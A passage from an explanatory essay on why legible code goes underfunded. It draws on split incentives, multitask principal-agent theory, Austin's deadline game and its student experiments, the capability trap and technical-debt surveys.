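Split incentives may do more damage where a few customers use most of the energy. Jessoe, Papineau and Rapson studied commercial buildings and found that tenant firms that paid for their own electricity used up to 14 percent less in summer. They estimate that fixing the split incentive for the largest tenth of commercial customers would save much more than fixing it for all homes in the country. Switching to tenant-paid contracts, with a separate meter for each tenant, would pay for itself in under a year. Many buildings had evidently not switched, so a split incentive can delay even an investment with a very quick return.

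Software probably resembles the commercial buildings in this respect. A split between author and maintainer matters a great deal for the few modules that maintainers work on every week, but little for those that nobody changes. The number of teams with divided budgets would therefore be a poor guide to the hours they waste.

The comparison with landlords and tenants fails in several ways, some of which make the problem easier for software teams and some harder. Two teams in one company share a boss, who could simply give the authors the 40 hours, so the problem should be easier to solve there than in a rented house. A contractor and client have no common boss, which makes them closer to landlord and tenant. On the other hand, a landlord owns the building and can hope to recover the money through rent or a sale, while an author owns nothing and can't charge a successor for clear code. Maintainers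 also have no equivalent of a tenant's monthly heating bill to show them what confusion costs, only tasks that take longer than they might have. And insulation keeps working without attention, but a guide to a system becomes wrong unless maintainers update it, so they have to do part of the legibility work too.

### Don't authors care about whoever comes next?

The calculations assume that authors care only about their own hours, but many programmers take pride in clean code and would be embarrassed to leave a mess. They may also meet their successors again. In the Army data, 34 percent of job moves reunited people with former co-workers, well above what Adams and colleagues would expect from the supply of jobs and people. At Microsoft, 38 percent of the engineers whom Hilton and Begel surveyed had joined a team partly because a co-worker asked them to. An author who leaves a colleague hard-to-read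 code this year may want that colleague's recommendation next year.

Reputation of this kind works best among people who know each other. It does little to protect a stranger who opens the module in its third year and may not know who wrote it. Pride may not protect that stranger either. In *Misaligned Values in Software Engineering Organizations* (2018), a few managers said that over the previous ten years their engineers had become less loyal to the company and its products and more loyal to their own team's way of working, and that skilled developers had learned to change jobs often. These impressions may be unfair, but an engineer who is loyal to a team has less reason to worry about code the team has given up.

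Peer review is a stronger safeguard because it doesn't depend on goodwill alone. In code review, a colleague reads each change before it becomes part of the program and can refuse to approve it. *Factoring Expertise, Workload, and Turnover into Code Review Recommendation* cites separate studies at Google and Microsoft, which found that reviewing doubles the number of files developers know. The paper also found that ordinary review already reduces the risk from turnover, and it proposes software that would assign reviews partly to people who need to learn the files.

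Review is also an imperfect test of legibility, because the reviewer usually sits near the author, knows what the team is working on, and can ask questions. Code that makes sense to the reviewer may baffle someone who arrives two years later. Review can even reduce the pressure to write things down, since two people now have the knowledge, but it is lost once both have moved on. Stricter rules could help, but *Myth* cites a study of 9,977 open-source projects in which developers were less likely to contribute to projects with strict contribution guidelines.

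People who are willing to share what they know also need time to do it. At the space research center, nobody suggested that the senior engineers were indifferent to their successors, and some were already explaining past failures to new colleagues in person. But one interviewee said that when the center was short of staff, people had no time to write down what they had learned, so the senior engineers' knowledge went unrecorded.

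## Can managers see whether code is legible?

The senior engineers at the space research center needed a manager to set aside time for them to write down what they knew. A manager who does this gives up visible output for a benefit that may be hard to see. The same is true of a manager who gives an author the 40 hours so that another team can save 108. That manager has to know which modules deserve the time and, later, whether the author used it well.

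### Why a missed date is easier to see than confusing code

A manager can check whether a feature shipped on time without reading any code, but the only direct test of legibility is to have someone who did not build the system try to understand it. Researchers run this test and, according to *Verifier Warnings Do Not Improve Comprehensibility Prediction* (2026), measure readers' ratings of the code, their answers to questions about what it does, and the time they need to understand it. A manager could run the same test on the 40-hour module, but would have to pay a developer from another team to study it, and then do the same for the next module.

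The savings from legible code are even harder to observe. If legibility lets a maintainer change a module in five hours instead of eight, the timesheet shows the five hours worked but not the three saved.

Bad code eventually causes delays, but a delay alone doesn't show what caused it. Wiese gives the example of a developer who discovers that technical debt has turned a two-day change into a two-week one. The project manager delivers a week late, and the customer considers switching to another product. The customer can see that the work is late, but it is much harder to tell from outside whether the code, the developer or the original estimate was at fault. The developer also has an obvious motive to blame the code.

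In a conference talk, Avgeriou (2017) showed a grid by the software engineer Philippe Kruchten that sorts a team's pending work by value and visibility. New features and good architecture add value, while defects and technical debt reduce it, but only features and defects are visible. This helps explain why defects get attention even though fixing them adds nothing new, since somebody complains about them. Nobody outside the team has a reason to complain about a module that merely takes a long time to understand.

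### Rewarding the part that managers can measure

When managers can observe one part of a job but not another, they may reward only the part they can observe. The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out when that is a mistake. In their model, a worker divides their attention among several tasks for an employer. The worker is content to do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and doesn't mind which tasks it goes to. Getting more work out of them takes a bonus, but a bonus for one task also draws attention away from the others.

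In one of their examples, a homeowner hires a contractor to remodel a house and can tell whether the work is finished on time but can't measure attention to detail. For a fixed payment, the contractor will put in a normal amount of work and divide it as the homeowner asks. If the homeowner adds even a small bonus for finishing on time, every hour spent on detail costs the contractor part of the bonus, so the contractor puts all the hours into speed. If a job done without any care is worthless to the homeowner, a fixed payment is better than any bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that this is why home remodeling contracts rarely reward timely completion, while contracts for commercial buildings, where buyers can specify and check quality, often do.

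Software doesn't fit this example exactly. A confusing billing module still sends out correct bills, and few authors would abandon every sensible name for a small bonus. For jobs like this, the model gives a less drastic answer. Suppose a company can measure feature work exactly and legibility work not at all, and its authors do some legibility work without a bonus. The best bonus for each hour of feature work is then

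$$\alpha = v_F - k\,v_L$$

Here *v<sub>F</sub>* and *v<sub>L</sub>* are the values to the company of one more hour of feature work and one more hour of legibility work. The number *k* is how many hours of legibility work an author drops for each hour the bonus adds to feature work. If feature work were an author's only task, *k* would be zero and the bonus would equal the full value of the feature work.

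On the 40-hour module, legibility work saves the company 94 hours at a 10 percent discount rate, or about 2.35 hours per hour of work. Suppose an hour of feature work is worth one hour of the maintainers' time. If each additional hour of feature work displaces 12 minutes of legibility work, the best bonus is about half the value of the feature work. If it displaces about 26 minutes, the best bonus is zero, even though the company can measure the features perfectly.

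Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider an asset whose value nobody can measure, and code is a fairly good example. An employer who owns the asset should pay a fixed wage, because a bonus for output would lead the worker to neglect upkeep. Strong incentives suit an independent contractor who owns the asset and loses money by neglecting it. Fast-food chains seem to follow this pattern. Franchisees keep at least 90 percent of their sales, while the managers of very similar company-owned restaurants typically get no incentive pay. A fixed-price software contract has the combination to avoid, because the contractor has a strong incentive to finish quickly but hands the code over to the client.

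Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest grouping tasks by how easy they are to measure, so that one worker does the measurable tasks for a strong bonus and another does the rest for a wage. A company could have one developer build a feature and another write the user guide. But it can't assign the code's names and structure to a second developer, because the first chooses them while writing the feature. Holmstrom and Milgrom have the same reservation about factory work, where a person paid by the piece can always work faster by taking less care.

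Hidden quality causes problems between companies too. Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) showed that if buyers can't tell good used cars from bad ones, both sell at the same price, so owners of good cars may not sell. A contractor who loses a bid because a rival skipped the legibility work and offered a lower price is in a similar position to those owners.

Most programmers earn a salary, so in one respect companies already do what the theory recommends. But programmers also want promotions, and managers can still notice who is behind schedule. StickyMinds' *Will tighter deadlines improve software quality* quotes a developer who said that people who spent too long on testing were criticized for low productivity, but that "No one ever, ever got a bad review for shoving out sloppy, unmaintainable software."

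### Two developers and an impossible deadline

Robert Austin of Harvard Business School modeled this pressure in *The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development* (2001). The developers in his model care about quality but fear that missing a deadline will harm their careers. *Turn Up the Schedule Pressure, Improve the Quality, Says O.R. Study* (2001), a summary by INFORMS, which published the paper, recounts one of his cases. Developers who were late installing software in a new factory took a shortcut that they knew would eventually crash the system, by which time their part in it would be less obvious. They met the deadline, but the software failed a few months later, and the shutdown cost more than a delay would have.

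In Austin's game, two developers report to the same manager. Each has a task whose deadline has a chance *p* of being unrealistic. Developers with realistic deadlines do good work on time. A developer with an unrealistic deadline can either do the work well and report a delay, or take a shortcut and deliver on time. The manager can't detect shortcuts, and neither developer knows whether the other's deadline is realistic.

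A developer who reports a delay while the other delivers on time looks bad and suffers a career penalty *C*. If both report delays, neither looks worse, so neither suffers the penalty. Shortcuts damage the company's reputation, which penalizes both developers by *Q*<sub>1</sub> if one takes a shortcut and *Q*<sub>2</sub> if both do. Austin assumes that *C* is larger than *Q*<sub>2</sub>, which is larger than *Q*<sub>1</sub>. The table shows the average penalty for a developer who has just received an unrealistic deadline.

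| Choice | Other developer always reports delays | Other developer always takes shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Report the delay | (1 − *p*)*C* | *C* + *pQ*<sub>1</sub> |
| Take the shortcut | *Q*<sub>1</sub> | (1 − *p*)*Q*<sub>1</sub> + *pQ*<sub>2</sub> |

Suppose the other developer is honest. Reporting a delay then costs *C* only if the other developer had a realistic deadline, which has a probability of 1 − *p*. Taking the shortcut costs *Q*<sub>1</sub> for certain. Honesty is therefore at least as good as a shortcut when (1 − *p*)*C* ≤ *Q*<sub>1</sub>, or

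$$p \ge 1 - \frac{Q_1}{C}$$

Above this threshold, honesty by both developers is an equilibrium, meaning neither would gain by changing only their own choice. Shortcuts by both are also an equilibrium, whatever the value of *p*. A developer who always takes shortcuts is never late, so an honest developer working alongside one always incurs *C*, which is more than the reputational damage from a shortcut.

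If *C* is 4, *Q*<sub>1</sub> is 2 and *Q*<sub>2</sub> is 3, the threshold is 0.5. When 40 percent of deadlines are unrealistic, a developer with an honest colleague loses 2.4 points on average by reporting a delay and 2 by taking a shortcut. At 60 percent, the developer loses only 1.6 points on average by reporting a delay, because the colleague is more likely to be late as well.

Austin predicted that developers would choose honesty whenever it was an equilibrium. Below the threshold, everyone with an unrealistic deadline takes a shortcut, so the share of tasks with shortcuts equals *p*, the share with unrealistic deadlines. At the threshold, it falls to zero. A manager who added enough slack to reduce *p* from 0.6 to 0.45 would therefore raise the share of tasks with shortcuts from zero to 45 percent. Austin therefore concluded that slack does not always preserve quality and that aggressive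 deadlines can eliminate shortcuts. As INFORMS summarizes his advice, managers should add time to developers' estimates for planning and subtract time from them to set deadlines, so that few people regularly meet the deadlines and missing one carries little stigma.

A manager could also get honest reports by reducing *C*. If the penalty for being the only late developer is no more than *Q*<sub>1</sub>, the threshold is zero and honesty is an equilibrium at any *p*. The Shape of Code blog post *A prisoner's dilemma when agreeing to a management schedule* (2019) considers ignoring lateness in promotions but warns that developers might then always say they need more time. It concludes that the analysis has no practical use because nobody can estimate the penalties. That objection is stronger against raising *p* than against lowering *C*, because lowering *C* reduces the threshold even if nobody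 knows its value, while the model predicts more shortcuts if a manager raises *p* without reaching the threshold.

### Testing the game on students

*Impact of time pressure on software quality* (Basten, Müller and colleagues, 2021) reports the first experimental test of Austin's prediction, 20 years later. The participants were students near the end of a software development course at a German university. In the first experiment, 48 students played the game for points that converted into money, without writing any code. Each played 24 rounds with one partner and then 24 with another. After every round, they learned whether their partner had delivered high or low quality, but not whether the partner's deadline had been realistic. The penalties were the same as in the example, so the threshold was 0.5.

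In the second experiment, 124 students did simple tasks in HTML, the language of web pages, over 11 rounds. The researchers didn't tell them which round would be last, because some students in the first experiment had played differently in the final round, when their partner could no longer take revenge.

The table shows how often students facing an unrealistic deadline chose high quality and reported the delay. The last column gives the total number of shortcuts divided by the total number of tasks, including those with realistic deadlines.

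| Experiment | Chance of an unrealistic deadline | High quality when the deadline was unrealistic | Shortcuts as a share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points only | 0.4 | 24.6% | 30% |
| Points only | 0.6 | 58.0% | 25% |
| Points only | 0.75 | 56.3% | 33% |
| Points only | 0.9 | 78.7% | 19% |
| HTML tasks | 0.4 | 42.5% | 26% |
| HTML tasks | 0.5 | 55.4% | 24% |
| HTML tasks | 0.7 | 62.9% | 27% |
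| HTML tasks | 0.9 | 60.3% | 36% |

Austin's model predicts no high-quality choices at 0.4 and only high-quality ones at 0.5 and above. The students were more honest under greater pressure, but they did not jump suddenly to full honesty. In the points experiment, the share of high-quality choices was about the same at 0.6 and 0.75, and only at 0.9 did most pairs settle on honesty, mainly in the second half. Basten and colleagues conclude that the real threshold is higher than the theoretical one. In an earlier trial session with different penalties and a threshold of two thirds, students did not settle on honesty even at 0.9, so the researchers changed the penalties to lower the threshold.

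The effect was weaker in the HTML experiment, where the odds of choosing high quality at 0.9 were about twice those at 0.4, compared with 11 times in the points experiment. Basten and colleagues report statistically significant differences in both experiments, but their main test treats every choice as independent. The 904 choices in the HTML experiment came from 124 people, and each person's choices probably depended on what their partner had done. In a test that treated each pair as one observation, the trend was not significant in the HTML experiment (p = 0.173). In the points experiment, it was significant in the second half (p = 0.023 over all rounds) but not clearly in the first (p = 0.105).

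The last column of the table gives much weaker support for Basten and colleagues' suggestion that time pressure can be "software engineering's best friend". Raising the chance of an unrealistic deadline makes people more honest about each one, but also gives them more occasions to take shortcuts. Shortcuts per task fell clearly only when that chance was 0.9 in the points experiment, and in the HTML experiment they rose from 26 to 36 percent. The quality of a program depends on how many shortcuts it contains, so a team whose deadlines are realistic nine times out of ten would do better than either group at 0.9. Even if the team took a shortcut every time a deadline was unrealistic, only 10 percent of its tasks would contain one. Very few tasks would be late, whereas students at 0.9 reported delays on 70 percent of tasks in the points experiment and 55 percent in the HTML experiment.

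The students also had only points at stake, not careers. That may matter less than the timing of the penalty for poor quality, which came in the same round as the shortcut. In a company, much of the damage comes later. An author who counts future losses at 40 percent of their value, as in the earlier example of present bias, would treat a *Q*<sub>1</sub> of 2 as 0.8, and the threshold would rise from 0.5 to 0.8. An author with an even chance of leaving before the damage appeared would have a threshold of 0.75.

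Legibility is an especially hard case because an author who doesn't write down the reasons for a design may never suffer for it, whereas a shortcut that will crash a factory's software threatens the reputation of everyone who built it. For missing notes, *Q*<sub>1</sub> is therefore close to zero and the threshold is close to 1. Under constant pressure, many authors would then leave out these notes, and few would admit it.

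Basten and colleagues point out other ways the game differs from real work. Developers may take shortcuts even when a deadline is realistic, or work nights to meet one that isn't. Many developers also help estimate their own tasks and talk to each other every day, so they often know whether a colleague's deadline is reasonable. The researchers think the game fits traditional projects better than teams that work this closely together. Both experiments also assume, as Austin does, that shortcuts stay hidden, although managers have some ways of finding them.

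### Can metrics make legibility visible?

Managers could give less weight to delivery dates if they had a reliable measure of legibility. But *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026) notes that there is no single objective criterion for readability. Discussions of readability usually mention coding standards, the complexity of the paths through a program, maintainability estimates, and people's impressions of surface features such as line length and the number of comments.

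These measures are a poor guide to whether people understand a piece of code. *From Absolute to Relative Code Comprehensibility Prediction* (2025) reviews studies that found only small correlations between code metrics and human comprehension, and reports that McCabe's complexity measure, one of the best known, was ineffective. In one study, models that predicted how long people would take to understand code were off by about 30 percent on average. Suppose maintainers spend ten hours a month working out what the 40-hour module does, and the legibility work would cut that to seven. That is also a 30 percent difference, so a manager using such a model might not be able to tell whether the author had done the work.

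*QUPER-MAn* makes a better case for metrics. It sets targets using the CodeScene score, which combines more than 25 code smells, or patterns known to make programs harder for people to understand. The score separates files well on average but predicts little about any one of them. It could therefore help a manager find the worst files in a large program, but it would be a weak basis for judging one author's work in a single month.

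Automatic tools can also direct attention to the wrong problems. Kruchten, Nord and Ozkaya warn in *Technical Debt* that teams may treat whatever their tools detect as the only debt and ignore weaknesses in a system's structure or architecture. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory suggests that rewarding the tools' scores would give programmers a reason to shorten lines and add comments, which the tools can count, but no additional reason to explain why the team rejected the obvious design. Programmers could shift their effort this way without deliberately gaming the score.

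### Can technical managers and reviewers see it?

A manager who has written a lot of code can open a file and see that it is a mess. This experience should help. On the podcast Conversations about Software Engineering, Kruchten said that technical debt is a hard sell in some companies, especially when the people deciding a product's direction have never written much code. According to Wiese, IT managers often understand technical debt, and they usually know better than developers where deadline pressure comes from and how a delay affects the business. But they don't feel the effects of the debt directly. A manager who last changed the program three years ago may know that bad code slows people down, but not that it takes 3 hours of this team's time each month.

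Technical managers also have limited time to read code. Checking that the tests pass takes a minute, but judging whether a newcomer could follow a module requires reading it closely, and a manager who has followed the project from the beginning can no longer read it as a newcomer would. Technical managers probably help most by believing developers who say that a module is hard to work with, since these managers know what to ask and can check a few examples.

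Managers without technical training can learn what technical debt is, but that doesn't tell them which modules have it. In *The TechDebt Game*, Wiese, Heinrichs and Rusieshvili (2025) designed a board game that lets players experience technical debt. Developers and architects mostly recognized situations from their own work, while less experienced developers and non-technical players, such as the product owners who decide what a team does next, gained new insights. Many players said they planned to manage debt differently, although the researchers caution that the game may not change behavior in the long term. Ernst, Bellomo and colleagues, in *Measure It?*, observe that the debt metaphor helps non-technical people understand the problem, but that it is unclear whether any practices take it beyond communication.

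Code review weakens Austin's assumption that shortcuts stay hidden. Suppose a reviewer exposes a lone shortcut with probability *d*, and exposure does as much harm to a developer's career as being the only one to miss a deadline. The expected penalty for the shortcut rises from *Q*<sub>1</sub> to *Q*<sub>1</sub> + *dC*, and the threshold falls to

$$p = 1 - \frac{Q_1}{C} - d$$

With the penalties from the experiments, a reviewer who exposes one shortcut in four would lower the threshold from 0.5 to 0.25. This would burden everyone less than making 90 percent of deadlines impossible. For legibility, where *Q*<sub>1</sub> may be close to zero, the threshold would be about 1 − *d*, so reviewers would have to catch most shortcuts to keep people honest under only occasional pressure.

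Reviewers who know the project well may not catch many shortcuts, and they may not report the ones they catch. Shape of Code points out that review makes a lone shortcut easier to detect, but that two developers who both take shortcuts may not report each other. The equilibrium in which everyone takes shortcuts could therefore survive review, particularly in a team where every reviewer has an unrealistic deadline too. Review also informs a colleague rather than the manager. If the colleague writes "this is hard to follow" but approves the change, the manager still sees only that the team delivered on time.

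### Who has to approve the work?

Even when developers can show that code is hard to work with, someone has to agree to spend time on it. Bittencourt and Maciel (2026), in *Stakeholder Criteria in Technical Debt Decision-Making*, interviewed 11 software practitioners in Brazil, including project managers, business analysts and developers, about how they decide to take on technical debt and when they pay it back. They grouped the reasons people gave into six families:

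- value to clients and users
- pressure on time and resources
- the technical health of the system
- the evidence or intuition behind a decision
- organizational approval
- the effect on the team

Teams considered the same kinds of reasons when deciding whether to take a shortcut and whether to repay technical debt, but they needed a stronger case for repayment. A close deadline or an impatient client could justify a shortcut, often on informal judgment alone. To repay debt, a team needed authorization to take time away from features, so it had to show that the debt was doing harm. Time pressure worked against legibility in both decisions, because deadlines justified shortcuts and full schedules postponed repairs. One participant said that the team paid off debt "when we have more time, when there is a break."

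Bittencourt and Maciel describe three sources of tension in these decisions: whether the people in charge can see a problem, whether its consequences are immediate, and whether the people who notice it have the authority to act. Problems that reach clients tend to meet all three conditions. "If it is affecting the client, then we fix it right away," one participant said. Another said that data showing a recurring problem made it easier to get approval for a repair. A technical lead described persuading a client to pay for some of this work, which was "really not cheap".

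People can also miss a disagreement because they use the same word to mean different things. Bittencourt and Maciel give the example of "risk", which may mean a system failure to a technical lead, an unhappy client to a product manager and a delay to someone on the business side. A developer who warns that an unreadable module is risky may therefore be told that missing the release is a greater risk, and both people will think they have discussed the same thing.

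The study is small, its participants came from the researchers' professional networks, and it examined what people said about decisions rather than the decisions themselves. The researchers don't claim that the pattern holds across the industry. Still, the difference between permission and authorization fits Austin's model, in which a shortcut needs no approval but a delay means going to the manager. It also suggests that better information about code has to reach the person who controls the schedule, in terms that person cares about.

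It would be hard to get the 40 hours of legibility work on the module approved on these terms. An author short of time can skip the work without asking anyone, but somebody who wants to do it later has to request 40 hours that the team could spend on features. The evidence for that request is a loss of 3 hours a month, spread over several people's tasks, which is too little to cause an incident or a client complaint. The maintainers who lose the hours can see the problem, but if they work on another team, they have no say over the author's schedule.

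## Why does neglect continue after its costs are plain?

A company can easily overlook one unreadable module, but a whole unreadable program is much harder to overlook, because releases run late, repairs cause new faults, and the developers can usually say why. Many companies respond by demanding more output, which leaves even less time for repairs. Failure to see the costs therefore can't fully explain the neglect.

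Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, offer an explanation drawn mostly from outside software. The two MIT researchers conducted more than a dozen case studies, in industries from chemicals to cars, to learn why companies fail to adopt methods that work. One such method was total quality management, a way of finding and removing the causes of defects. Companies that took it seriously outperformed their competitors, but fewer than 10 percent of the Fortune 1000, a list of the largest American companies, had a well-developed program. Repenning and Sterman blame a cycle they call the capability trap, in which pressure for output leaves less time for improvement work, which lowers capacity and increases the pressure.

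### How the trap works

In their theory, performance is the time people spend working multiplied by their capability, or how much they get done in an hour. Working 20 percent longer might raise output by 20 percent, but only while the overtime lasts, whereas a gain in capability raises the output of every later hour. Capability also erodes as machines wear out, procedures go out of date and products change, so a team has to keep spending time on improvement just to maintain it. Legibility is part of a software team's capability, because maintainers get less done in an hour if they spend half of it working out what the code does.

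Improvement work produces results only after a delay, because people first have to find the cause of a problem and then devise and test a solution. Repenning and Sterman put the delay at a few months for simple processes, such as running a machine in a workshop, and at several years or more for complex ones, such as developing a new product.

When a team misses its target and the company won't hire, managers can push people to work harder. They can also help people work smarter, through training, better tools and time to remove the causes of problems. Each response is a balancing loop, in which a gap between target and performance prompts an effort that closes it. Working smarter takes time and sometimes fails, but it closes the gap for longer than working harder, which closes it almost at once.

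People who already work long hours can find more time only by taking shortcuts. They skip maintenance, training and documentation, and output rises because capability takes a while to decline. Repenning and Sterman give the example of a software engineer who skips the documentation to finish a project on time. She feels the full effect only weeks or months later, when she returns to fix bugs found in testing.

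Once capability does decline, the gap reopens and the team takes more shortcuts, so each round of pressure leads to another. The same loop can help a team whose capability is rising, because the team meets its targets with time to spare and can spend that time on further improvement. In most of the organizations that Repenning and Sterman studied, the loop drove capability down. To reverse it, a team has to accept lower output first, because improvement takes time from current work and the benefits come later.

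### A year in the trap

The following example is an illustration with made-up numbers, not data from a real team. A software team has 1,000 hours a month and spends 800 of them on features and 200 on improvement, such as tests, documentation and tidying. An hour of feature work at first produces one point of finished features, so the team finishes 800 points a month. Capability, *K*, starts at 1 and loses 5 percent of its value each month. The 200 hours of improvement make up exactly that loss, two months after the team does the work. If *I<sub>t</sub>* is the hours of improvement in month *t*, then

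$$K_{t+1} = 0.95\,K_t + 0.05\,\frac{I_{t-1}}{200}$$

and the month's output is *K* multiplied by the hours of feature work.

With an important release approaching, the team halves its improvement time to 100 hours. By month 7 it would finish only 798 points, slightly fewer than before the cut, so the manager demands more effort and the team gives up the remaining 100 hours.

| Month | Hours on features | Hours on improvement | Capability | Points finished |
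|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 800 | 200 | 1.00 | 800 |
| 1 | 900 | 100 | 1.00 | 900 |
| 3 | 900 | 100 | 0.98 | 878 |
| 6 | 900 | 100 | 0.91 | 817 |
| 7 | 1,000 | 0 | 0.89 | 887 |
| 9 | 1,000 | 0 | 0.82 | 824 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0 | 0.78 | 783 |
| 12 | 1,000 | 0 | 0.71 | 707 |

Halving the time a team spends on improvement keeps its output above the old level for six months, and then eliminating that time adds only three more. By month 10, output is below where it started, and the team can find more time only by working evenings. But the team still finishes 9,998 points over the year, compared with 9,600 for a team that made no cuts, and its cumulative total doesn't fall behind until month 15. A manager who left after a year would therefore have the stronger record.

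Recovery is slow. If the team returns to 200 hours of improvement in month 13, it finishes 537 points that month instead of 671. For four months it finishes less than it would have without the change, and it doesn't make up the lost output until month 21. Capability takes more than three years to return to within 5 percent of its starting level.

The timing depends on the assumptions. If capability eroded by 2 percent a month and 200 hours still held it steady, halving the improvement time would raise output for 14 months rather than 6. In the example, every hour of improvement is also equally useful. Under that assumption, the team would finish the most in the long run by spending half its time on improvement. That is too much for a real team, which would run out of useful repairs.

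### Two programs under one manager

*Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement* (Repenning and Sterman, 2002) examines a division of an American carmaker that made electronic components. One improvement program there succeeded and another failed, although the same general manager led both. The researchers interviewed 56 people and checked their accounts against company records.

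The successful program shortened the time parts spent in the factories. The general manager had found that one product took 18 days to make, and that workers added value to it for 0.5 percent of that time. Supervisors had daily output targets, so they hoarded unfinished parts to keep every machine busy and wouldn't stop a line to fix it even when much of its output was scrap. Between 1988 and 1995, the average time fell from about 15 days to less than one. This freed so much floor space that the company could drop two of five planned factories and save hundreds of millions of dollars.

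The failed program aimed to speed up product development through legibility. On top of their normal work, engineers had to document the uses and limits of each new technology and place it on a "bookshelf" of designs for other projects to reuse. When they first tried the new process, the bookshelf was nearly empty, so they relied on unproven technology, redid much of the design late in the project, and abandoned much of the process to meet the launch date. "The only thing they shoot you for around here is missing product launch," one engineer said. An engineering manager explained that an engineer who skipped the documentation finished her own project more efficiently but kept others from reusing her work. Her bosses were much more likely to notice a late project than missing documentation.

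Repenning and Sterman attribute the different outcomes mainly to delay. The factory program showed results within months, so the general manager didn't have to defend it for long. Product development projects took more than three years, and in that time the staff, the technology and the competition all changed, which made it hard to tell what the new process had achieved. The researchers predict that organizations are most likely to fall into the trap when improvements take a long time to show results, when much else changes in the meantime, and when people are already fully occupied. Legibility work often meets all three conditions.

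### Why managers blame the workers

Managers of the failed program said the engineers lacked discipline, and one suggested that this was a trait of Western culture. The engineers said they had no time to take the courses and learn the tools on top of their normal work.

Psychologists call the managers' mistake the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain what people do by their character rather than their situation. Repenning and Sterman argue that managers in a capability trap are especially prone to it. People look for causes close to a problem in time and place. The worker who produces a defect is standing next to it, while the maintenance that would have prevented it may have been skipped months earlier.

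Pressure then seems to prove the managers right. In one of Repenning and Sterman's examples, a manager needs six more productive hours a week from each person and decides that people are slacking. Under pressure, each person gives up two hours of breaks and web surfing and takes the other four from training and improvement. The manager sees six hours' worth of extra output and concludes that all six were slack, three times the true amount. In the made-up software team, the manager who demands more effort in month 7 sees output jump from 817 points to 887. When output falls again, the manager will probably conclude that people have gone back to slacking.

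As in Austin's deadline game, people have good reasons to hide their shortcuts. Engineers at one company called their weekly progress meeting the "liars' club", because everyone overstated their progress and hoped somebody else's problem would come out first. When managers discover the shortcuts, they trust people less and demand more reports, which take more time from the work. One boss made a project manager call in every hour until a late prototype met its specifications. The team soon solved the problem, which confirmed the boss's belief that the calls worked, although the team had already been working around the clock.

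Experience doesn't easily correct these beliefs. Repenning and Sterman cite experiments in which people managed simulated fisheries and fought simulated forest fires. Participants gave far too much weight to quick gains, so they overfished until their fleets lay idle and let their own headquarters burn down. People in real organizations get even less warning. A team that removes problems faster than new ones appear can cut its improvement time and still get better for a while, so the cut looks safe. When a team tries to escape the trap, its output falls first, and it may conclude that the improvement program doesn't work.

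### Who gets the credit

The 2001 article takes its title from a car company engineer's remark that "nobody ever gets credit for fixing problems that never happened." Repenning and Sterman give several reasons why people prefer correcting defects to preventing them. Defects are easier to see than their causes, as in Kruchten's grid. Correcting a defect also produces a quick and fairly certain result. It seems to recover the money already spent on the defective product, too, though that money is gone either way.

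Promotions reinforce the preference. Companies in the trap depend on people who rescue late projects and stopped production lines, so they promote them, and those people later favor others like themselves. A project leader told Repenning and Sterman that he had risen this way. In software, an author whose note stops a maintainer from deleting an odd-looking line has no incident to point to, while the person who restores a failed billing system does, even if that person caused the failure by leaving out such a note.

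### Two software products

In *Capability erosion dynamics*, Rahmandad and Repenning (2016) studied two software organizations that developed in opposite directions despite similar settings and technology. They found that managers who learn from experience, adjusting the workload step by step to find the level that works best, can systematically overload their team and damage it. They call this the adaptation trap.

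*Dynamics of Platform-based Product Development*, an earlier paper by Rahmandad based on about 70 interviews at a large technology company, makes the mechanism easier to follow by comparing two products code-named Alpha and Beta. Alpha, a program for managing customer relations, had a team of about 150 people and had once led its market, but lost that position because of two years of delays and poor quality. Beta, part of a telephone switch, had more than 80 people and consistently delivered good software on time. Alpha's developers had little time for code reviews or detailed requirements. Urgent repairs for individual customers took up 30 to 50 percent of Alpha's development resources, compared with less than 10 percent of Beta's. One "minor" release of Alpha included more than 1,000 bug fixes and took as much work as a major one.

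Rahmandad built a simulation in which pressure makes developers work faster but also make more errors. They finish more features up to a point, after which rework outweighs the extra speed. The simulated team normally meets a demand of six features a month. If demand rises to ten for four months, the team speeds up, clears the backlog and returns to normal. If demand rises to 13 instead, the team passes a tipping point. It finishes fewer features than before and the backlog keeps growing, even after demand returns to six.

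The adaptation trap arises because customers report faults months after a release. A manager who raises the workload sees more features at first, so they raise it again and settle on a level the team can't sustain once repairs begin. Poor code also causes errors in later code built on it. Rahmandad lists documentation among the influences on the quality of this later work, so a team that skips it under pressure makes its next release harder too.

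These cases give the theory limited support. Alpha had been through several acquisitions and mergers, which could also have harmed its code. Both products belonged to one company, and Rahmandad acknowledges that the findings may not apply elsewhere. The simulation shows that pressure and delayed repairs can produce a decline like Alpha's, but he built it from the same interviews, so it is not an independent test.

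### What practitioners blame

Surveys can show whether deadline pressure is a common cause of technical debt. *Prevalence, Common Causes and Effects of Technical Debt* (Ramač, Mandić and colleagues, 2021) pools the results of InsighTD, a series of surveys that research teams in different countries ran with the same questions. It covers 653 valid responses from Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Serbia and the United States, collected between mid-2018 and the end of 2019. Respondents described an example of technical debt that had significantly affected one of their projects and explained its causes in their own words. They also listed up to five causes they thought most likely to lead to debt in general. The researchers sorted the answers into eight categories.

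| Category of cause | Mentions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and management | 725 | Poor leadership, working for several clients at once |
| Development issues | 473 | Lack of quality, old systems |
| Methodology | 389 | Skipped tests, poor division of tasks |
| Lack of knowledge | 311 | Inexperience, missing information |
| People | 208 | Overconfidence, not sharing knowledge |
| Organizational | 133 | Lack of training, low priority for the project |
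| External factors | 119 | Discontinued components |
| Infrastructure | 42 | Unsuitable tools or platforms |

Tight deadlines were by far the most common single cause of technical debt in the survey. Poor planning, ineffective project management and prioritizing output over quality also ranked high. The most common effects of the debt were late delivery, code that was hard to maintain, and rework. Deadlines therefore lead to debt, which leads to delays, as the capability trap predicts. But the survey didn't cover whether one delay had caused the next shortcut, so it can't show that the cycle repeats.

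The researchers recruited respondents through personal contacts, industry groups and online forums, so the sample may not represent the industry. Half of the respondents were developers, and only about 17 percent led or managed projects. Developers who blame deadlines may be as biased as managers who blame developers. Still, respondents also often mentioned inexperience, overconfidence and a failure to share knowledge, which more time alone wouldn't fix.

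### How strong is the evidence?

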